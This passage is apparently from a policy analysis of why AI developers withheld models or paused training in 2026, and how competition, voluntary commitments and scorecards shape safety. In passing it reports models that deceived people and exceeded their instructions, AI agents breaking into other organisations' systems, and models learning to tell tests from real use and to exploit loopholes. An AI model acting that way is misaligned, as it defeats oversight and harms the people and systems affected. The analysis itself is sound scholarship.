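A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release also implies that the model is powerful. Critics accused OpenAI of promoting GPT-2 this way. Withholding the model brought the company far more press coverage than another research paper would have. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, although it had other reasons to invest.

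The charge fits Mythos better, because Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026, a period that included the model's limited release. But the company's revenue was also growing extremely fast, which may explain the whole increase in valuation.

GPT-6 Astra's release shows that a warning can closely resemble a sales pitch. OpenAI president Greg Brockman called the model a "generational leap" on the same day the company rated it "critical" for cyberattacks. He also told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

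Jackson expected people to make the same charge about GPT-6.1 Astra and offered two replies. The first is that many people who work on AI believe it is dangerous. This is true, but sincere people can also benefit from publicity. The second, stronger reply is that after the fall in chip shares two weeks earlier, OpenAI must have known that talk about safety could alarm investors.

OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also makes publicity a less likely motive. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and OpenAI slowed Astra in August, because the models were too capable. But OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived people and exceeded its instructions, which no business wants from an assistant with access to its files. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and a company that wants publicity usually makes its own announcement.

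Withholding a model can be an act of caution even when it is also good publicity. The test is whether outsiders can verify that the developer gave something up. The accusation that a developer withheld a model for publicity matters most when the developer gave up almost nothing, as with GPT-2, or may not have had the computing power to serve the model anyway, as with Mythos.

### What set off each decision

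Public pressure did not directly trigger any of these decisions. Chatbot companies, by contrast, changed their rules for minors within days or weeks of a lawsuit or a news story.

| Decision | Immediate trigger | Time until wide release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The developer's own judgment of the risk | Almost nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal tests | About two months, for a safer version |
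| GPT-5.6 | A government request | About ten weeks at most, for a stronger model |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The developer's own judgment of the risk | No known delay |
| OpenAI's restrictions in July | An incident | Not a release decision |
| OpenAI's slowdown of Astra | Internal tests | 27 days |
| Anthropic's training pause | Incidents | Not a release decision |
| OpenAI's training pause in September | Incidents | Not a release decision |
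| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Two to seven weeks, for its successor |

The longest delay was also the earliest, when OpenAI had no customers to lose. A few weeks may be enough to fix a particular fault, or it may be the longest a company thinks it can wait. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, however many weeks that takes.

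Knowing what triggered a decision to hold back a model or pause training isn't enough to determine how much public fear mattered, because fear may have made the developer respond faster to the trigger.

### Would test results have been enough?

On one reading, public fear played little part in these decisions, because the developers' own tests and incidents explain them. OpenAI's framework specified what to do about a model with "critical" abilities, and in August the company followed it. Andrea Baronchelli, an academic quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, found it "peculiar" that anyone would debate withholding a model that had failed its safety tests, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars with faulty brakes. A developer also has selfish reasons to keep its models under control, since its own systems are the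 first that an escaped model can damage.

The subject of the tests also supports this reading, since the public mostly fears for jobs and children, while these decisions were about hacking, deception and unauthorized actions. In September 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reported that concern about AI had reached "a fever pitch," but Gallup's respondents still rarely named AI as the country's most important problem. Concern was probably strongest among journalists, lawmakers and people in the industry.

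On the other reading, fear gave the developers a reason to obey their own rules, because it meant that a company that had just had one security incident could expect much harsher treatment after a second. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Most states elect their attorneys general, so these officials have reason to care what voters fear. In July, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Rep. Lieu presents as a response to the summer's security incidents.

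A hypothetical example shows how both readings can be partly right. Suppose releasing a model is worth 100 to its developer. The table gives the expected loss from an incident.

| What the tests suggest | An incident would cost 400 | An incident would cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of an incident | 20 | 50 |
| 20% chance of an incident | 80 | 200 |

The developer withholds the model only when the expected loss is more than 100, which happens only if the tests look bad and an incident would be expensive. Neither bad results nor a hostile public is enough alone to stop the release. The first reading requires that an incident would have been expensive enough even with a calm public, because of damage to the company's systems, claims from victims and lost business customers. That is possible, and these costs were certainly large.

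Developers can also weaken or drop their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause training, and in August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. OpenAI could have weakened its rule about "critical" models before applying it. But doing so within weeks of the Hugging Face incident would have looked very bad, and California's 2025 law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If public concern helped to pass that law, it made the rule harder to ignore. Concern may also have helped to create the rule, since OpenAI wrote most of the framework in 2023, when Americans' worry about AI jumped.

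OpenAI's employees also put pressure on the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without the August pause. OpenAI had already lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams. Nolan quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether the pauses were a success for the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier." The letter can't have caused OpenAI's first restrictions, which began immediately after the Hugging Face incident, but it may have helped prolong the slowdown. The employees' pressure is only weak evidence that public fear influenced OpenAI, because most of their worry seems to have come from the models themselves.

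OpenAI's two decisions in September are the best evidence for the second reading. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra. Jackson points out that Britain's AI Security Institute found in simulations that this model carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. On September 28 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over what sounds like a similar fault. Between the two dates, Coxon resigned and gave a warning, the executives called for a slowdown, and more incidents were disclosed. Altman also told Shontell that he would stand up to investors if he had to stop development.

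This comparison has weaknesses. GPT-6.1 was more prone to deception than earlier models, so it may have failed a standard that GPT-6 passed. It was also probably a smaller improvement, so OpenAI had less to lose by withholding it. The institute published its results on the day the second decision became public, so OpenAI may not have known about them when it released GPT-6.

Tests and incidents are probably enough to explain what OpenAI did in July and August. They seem to explain its actions in late September less well, when withholding a model meant disappointing customers just before a major conference, but the public evidence doesn't rule them out. If OpenAI published scores on the same tests for GPT-6.1 and the model it had released less than four weeks earlier, outsiders could see whether GPT-6.1 was much worse. If the scores were close, the change in public mood would be a much more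 likely explanation.

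## How competition weakens the response

A developer that holds back a model gives its rivals time to win customers with theirs. It may fear falling behind more than it fears criticism. The best-documented case is Google's handling of chatbots between 2020 and 2023. The company worried about bad publicity for years, then released its product anyway.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today. In August 2022, Google began letting the public try a limited version of Meena's successor, LaMDA, in an experimental app.

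Fear of bad publicity partly caused the delay. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) describes frustration among Google employees who thought the company kept its best technology out of products for fear of problems such as bias. An employee raised the issue at a staff meeting in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk," according to Entrepreneur. Three years later, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told a Stanford audience that "we were too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (*Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025).

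Google had other reasons to wait. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and it could make the company liable if the answer is harmful. Brin also admitted that Google hadn't taken the technology seriously enough. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, thought the company lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. If Gebru was right, public criticism restrained Google mainly because it had little to lose by waiting.

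Google risked losing business if it waited to release AI products, because people could use ChatGPT instead of its search engine, a business worth $149 billion. Chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a "code red," and Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023, according to Deccan Herald. Google still prioritized accuracy and safety for a planned search chatbot, but it set a lower bar for other products, aiming to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation rather than prevent them.

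Google lowered its standards for some harms but not for others. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg story published in Insurance Journal, reports what Jen Gennai told her staff in December 2022. Gennai led the group that reviewed products against the company's AI principles. She said products still needed a score of 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% on fairness might be enough, instead of 99%. The public would probably have been least willing to forgive a failure on child safety, where Google kept its strictest standard.

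On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a service running on LaMDA that Pichai called "experimental" (Fortune, 2023). Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of an experiment. When Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in a promotional demonstration, Google lost about $100 billion in market value, or 7%, according to ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. Investors may have been reacting to the mistake itself or to the impression that Google had fallen behind Microsoft, and a company worried about falling behind has a reason to hurry.

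Employees who tested Bard also found serious faults. One called it "a pathological liar," and another reported that its scuba diving advice could kill people. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking the company not to launch it. In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. According to people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that it wasn't the reviewers' job to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, that she had added risks to their list, and that a group of senior leaders made the decision. Google released Bard to some users on March 21. A Google vice president, Elizabeth Reid, later denied in court that the company had rushed it, according to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*

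Google was still afraid of criticism when it released Bard. In the same presentation that set out the lower bar, it predicted more pressure for regulation because of "rising concerns about misinformation, harmful content, bias, copyright." Pew's measure of public concern jumped during the same months. Google became less cautious just as public fear was rising fastest, because the risk of waiting had grown even more.

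The public also seems to have judged OpenAI, the newcomer, less harshly than the big companies. A Google employee told the Washington Post that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for", so it could get away with more. OpenAI had the least to fear from a scandal and moved first, which forced the famous companies to choose between their reputations and their market share. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things they could fix later.

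### Less time for testing

The clearest figures on how testing has changed come from a Financial Times investigation of OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI allowed six months to test GPT-4 in 2023, but two years later it was giving some testers less than a week, according to City A.M.'s *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester told the Financial Times.

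OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Goldbach (2025) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, as saying that it had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time when a test consists of thousands of questions with known answers, but it helps less when experts have to explore what a model can do. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

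The testers also complained about what OpenAI tested. Some tests used checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its training is complete. According to The Decoder, a former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI had given an older model, GPT-4o, extra training to see whether it could then solve a biological task, but had published no such result for newer models. A developer that skips this extra training may underestimate what a determined user could get a model to do.

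A week of testing may also reveal less than it once did. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests.

Developers seldom publish how long they tested a model, so for 2026 release dates have to substitute for testing times. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It then planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within about eight weeks, canceled it, and released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6. The intervals exaggerate the acceleration, since OpenAI released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and can number its models as it likes. But at one release every ten weeks, a model that spent six months in testing would be two or three versions behind when it came out.

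The time between releases doesn't show how carefully a developer tested each model, because a developer can test several at once. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that it sometimes accepted delays. Safety frameworks don't always guarantee regular testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for testing frequency because its framework set no schedule based on time or computing power. The developer said only that it "typically" repeated its tests as a model neared or completed training.

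### Rules with an exception for rivals

Some developers have written competition into their safety rules. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the revision also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's next major release, o3, didn't need the exception because OpenAI concluded that the model fell below the "high" level in all three categories of danger it tracked.

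Before using the exception, OpenAI would have to confirm that a rival had released such a system and conclude that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that one company's safeguards achieve less once a dangerous system is available.

This reasoning works better for some dangers than others. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, a second unprotected model may not help them much. But a model that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger, whatever other models exist. Suppose an unprotected model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in this way and a protected one has a 1% chance. With one of each, the total risk is about 5%. If the second developer also removes its protections, the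 risk rises to about 8%. OpenAI's conditions should rule out the exception in such a case, but OpenAI itself would decide whether they are met.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment it had made in 2023 to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Under the revised policy, it would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts and to publish more about its models' risks.

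Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) summarizes his reasons as competitive pressure and the need to stay flexible enough to remain viable. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

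Voss makes the obvious criticism that companies can revise voluntary commitments whenever they become commercially inconvenient. Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation group, told Time that without fixed limits, danger could increase gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Fixed limits also help the public apply pressure, because outsiders can point to a broken promise much more easily than they can show that Anthropic has misjudged its place in the race or the size of the risk.

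In Anthropic's defense, a pledge that the company would abandon at the critical moment gives people false confidence, and withdrawing it beforehand is more honest. Anthropic also paused some training that August without the old commitment in place. But if every developer bases its rules on what its rivals do, the least careful one strongly influences the rest. Public pressure on a relatively careful company then achieves little unless it also reaches the least careful one.

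### Why executives called for a joint slowdown

A developer loses customers if it slows down alone, but it should keep roughly the customers it has if its competitors slow down too. This is the main reason executives who had spent years racing one another asked for a joint slowdown in September 2026. Their companies' AI agents had also broken into other organizations' systems that summer, and a joint slowdown would let them respond without giving up their competitive positions.

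Dario Amodei published the most detailed plan on September 12. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) compares it with other executives' responses.

| Executive | Position on a joint slowdown | Proposal or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | For | Outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between developers with help from democratic governments, and talks with authoritarian ones |
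| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For | National safety requirements and cooperation between developers, with or without government support |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For | A standards body, probably funded by the industry, that would design tests |
| Elon Musk, xAI | For | Developers test one another's models for a week or two before release |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Partly for | "Deliberate pacing," but not under the control of a few companies |
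| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each company should make sure its own models are safe |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces are enough, without new laws |

Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have offices, access badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access" to the developer's work. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Such access may be the most useful part of the plan, because developers are unlikely to slow down for long unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same.

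Altman made clear he didn't want to stop. He expected progress to remain rapid, but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because monitoring and other safety work were expensive. A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would support international rules on when to slow or stop development.

Zuckerberg argued that developers already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, so they have every incentive to go only as fast as they safely can. Legal liability has led chatbot companies to change their products for minors. But a developer can't lose more than it is worth, so liability works least well for the catastrophes that worried Amodei. Zuckerberg and Huang also had business reasons to object. A company trying to catch up has more to lose from a slowdown than one already ahead,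 and Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models.

### Distrust, antitrust law and China

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) argues that distrust of AI companies is the main obstacle to a pause. Critics including David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dismissed calls for oversight as "regulatory capture," in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A slowdown organized by the leading developers could keep them in the lead. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, so the same people who warned of disaster were telling investors about huge future profits.

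Distrust extends to the people who might check on the developers. Anthropic suggested METR as an evaluator, but skeptics pointed to METR's financial and personal ties to the company. Many safety organizations employ people who used to work for the developers or accept free use of their models. Public fear makes a joint slowdown popular, but many frightened people don't trust the companies to organize it.

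Antitrust law is another obstacle. American courts generally treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output much like an agreement to fix prices. A joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output, because customers would wait longer for better models while paying the same subscription. Safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to dangerous construction. The Court left Congress to decide whether to exempt such an industry.

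On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, which is harder than showing that their executives said similar things in public. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release dates with one another.

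Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one. They may both be right, because sharing test results or letting evaluators in doesn't restrict what anyone sells, while agreeing to delay the next model probably does. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law allows. Companies can also avoid most of the problem by asking together for a law that slows all of them, since antitrust law generally doesn't punish joint lobbying.

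Opponents of a slowdown also argue that it would let China overtake the United States. Olson reports that few people expect China to join a voluntary pause, and Amodei acknowledged that getting its cooperation would be difficult. Many American companies use Chinese models because they are cheaper and easier to customize. If American developers slowed down, the government might have to anger businesses by restricting those models to keep more of them from switching.

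Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long slowdown than against a short one. If American developers are six months ahead, they can spend some of that time on testing and still be ahead afterwards. The argument is much stronger if the lead is only a few weeks, or if Chinese developers can quickly copy whatever the Americans release. It also assumes that the leading country would get most of the benefit from advanced AI even if neither country could control it. The executives who wanted a slowdown doubted this.

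### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators once policed one another, in large part because the public feared nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the accident made people afraid of reactors everywhere, and regulators stopped licensing new ones for a time. All operators suffered for the mistakes of one, and another accident might have closed the whole industry.

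Before the end of the year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear them in front of their peers. The operators' jointly owned insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of these reforms *Hostages of Each Other*.

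Safety improved considerably. The average reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980, but about one a year by the early 1990s. Federal regulators had also become stricter, so INPO was not solely responsible, and it sometimes needed their help. The owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania did little about years of INPO criticism until 1987, when regulators closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty.

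Chemical companies had less success regulating themselves without inspections or penalties. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. Some members apparently benefited from the code's good reputation without doing the work. When companies share a reputation, each has a reason to want the others to behave well but may be tempted to leave the work to them.

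Another advantage nuclear operators had over AI developers was that they hardly competed. Most were regional monopolies, so an operator in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Ohio how to run its reactor better. An INPO inspector had no reason to invent faults in another company's plant. Musk thinks competitors who tested one another's models would "have an incentive to keep the others honest," and they would look hard for problems. But they would also gain customers by delaying a rival's release, and could learn its secrets during testing.

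### Do AI developers share a reputation?

The history of airline advertising suggests that one company's talk about danger can hurt a whole industry. Gioino recounts that by the 1930s, airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in advertisements because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am nevertheless advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats in the 1980s. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Gioino cites an aviation security expert who says the disaster convinced airlines to stop using the word "safe" in advertising.

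Gioino thinks Anthropic is making Pan Am's mistake. One of Anthropic's television advertisements showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Gioino argues that viewers concluded all AI companies, including Anthropic, were dangerous. Amodei disagrees and blames the public's low opinion of AI on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised.

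The comparison explains why airlines stopped talking about safety, but not how they made flying safer, which they did largely by working with regulators and one another. In the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past accidents and agreed on measures to prevent more. Airlines, unlike nuclear operators, compete fiercely for customers, so competitors can cooperate in this way. But airlines also had a regulator that could ground their planes and an independent agency that investigated every crash.

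Voters and lawmakers seem to judge AI developers as a group more than customers do. Pollsters usually ask about "AI" rather than about particular companies, and when two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed a law that would also cover OpenAI's rivals. Customers do distinguish between companies, as the campaign to cancel ChatGPT showed.

A developer may profit from a rival's scandal. Suppose the scandal brings it new customers worth 100 and leads to new rules that cost it 40. It gains 60 and has no financial reason to help prevent the next scandal. If the rival instead causes a disaster that brings the developer the same new customers but leads to rules costing it 400, the developer loses 300 and has a financial reason to inspect its rival beforehand. This may be why a summer of AI agents breaking into other organizations' computers produced a joint plan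 like Amodei's, while a year of lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers produced none.

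## Promises and public relations in place of caution

A developer that thinks it can't slow down can still promise to be careful, and making the promise requires almost no sacrifice. To find out whether a promise was only a gesture, outsiders need to know exactly what the company said it would do and by when, who could see whether it did, and what had happened by the deadline.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This was an unusually good promise because it specified an amount and a time period and would have required OpenAI to give something up. But OpenAI didn't publish how it divided its computing power, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping the promise. In May 2024, the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved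 it. The magazine Fortune then reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to giving it 20%. The public learned this only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

Journalists rarely follow a single promise this closely, but several groups of researchers have scored many companies' promises at once.

### The White House commitments

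In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models for dangers and to protect them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their coauthors.

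The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Scores on individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Test for every kind of risk the commitments name | 2 |
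| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies kept the promise to describe what their models can do, which their sales departments would have wanted anyway. They did worst at protecting their models' weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.)

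The method is unfair to companies that act on a commitment without publishing what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its models. Some of the companies hardly develop models. Other scores are generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

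The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI would probably have tested its models and published reports about them without a promise to the White House. The promises made in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that signed had no obligations until it built one. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to explain what they did differently as a result.

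### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more precise promises, and the number later grew to 20. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance.

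The deadline made it easy to check whether the companies had published anything. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 still hadn't published a framework by November 2025. That count may be slightly too high, since METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with no framework, and notes that IBM had summarized its existing rules and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

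The published frameworks were mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These standards are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, which left them largely free not to take those steps.

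This study graded only what companies wrote, so a company that ignored its excellent document would outscore a careful company with a short one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes two ways an outside reviewer could check conduct instead. The reviewer could grade each promise as the company wrote it, but vague wording would leave a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company could first turn its promises into specific internal controls, which are easier to follow than vague requirements.

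### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. No company got more than a C− for existential safety, which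 includes plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all signed the Seoul commitments, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It thought that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. The panel concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice."

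The Index has its own limitations. Its evidence ends on June 3, 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and more than two months before the company announced its pauses in training. The grades therefore reflect neither event. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Some of the experts campaign for stricter rules, as does the institute.

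A company's willingness to talk may also affect its grade. Only five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). The panel criticized Mistral partly because its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI. A company that sincerely doubts the danger may therefore do worse than one that sounds worried but behaves no differently. Anthropic came first or second in all three scoring exercises, but it also publishes more than most companies, so it is hard to tell how much its scores reflect better conduct rather than better documentation.

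Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Index after publishing a more detailed framework. The Index itself may encourage such improvements, but legal deadlines are at least as good an explanation. The institute notes that several companies expanded their frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

### The chemical industry's promise

Responsible Care, the code that American chemical companies adopted after the Bhopal disaster, has a much longer record. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so those with good safety records suffered too. The industry's trade association created the code in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

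The program listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox's finding that members improved more slowly than other companies came from federal records of toxic emissions at 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left the program during the study. The data therefore gave no sign that the program helped and only weak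 evidence that it did harm. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the program, which is evidence that some members only wanted its good reputation. Membership then made them harder to distinguish from cleaner companies. The industry was also trying to protect its own reputation, which it could do by changing what people thought about pollution instead of reducing it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that an accident at one company did less harm to the others after the program began, which suggests that the industry had some success.

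Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that members may have improved slowly because companies that struggled to cut pollution were more likely to join. To account for this, they predicted whether a company would join from conditions at its other plants. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey, for instance, might push a company into the program without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

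The program did much better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a drop of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller drop of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The program may have worked better on accidents because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its employees, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbors. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary programs should work best against faults that hurt the developer, such as a model breaking into the developer's own systems, and worst against harm to outsiders.

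Hiring auditors may not be enough to fix a weak program. From 2005, the association required members to be certified by an outside auditor. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They didn't study pollution, which certification could still have affected. The AI companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire auditors could get the same result if nothing happens to a company that fails its audit.

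The program still exists, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24% reduction in the most serious category of process accidents. That is good news if accurate, but the figure comes from the trade association's own members and doesn't show whether they did better than other companies.

### Improving AI's image

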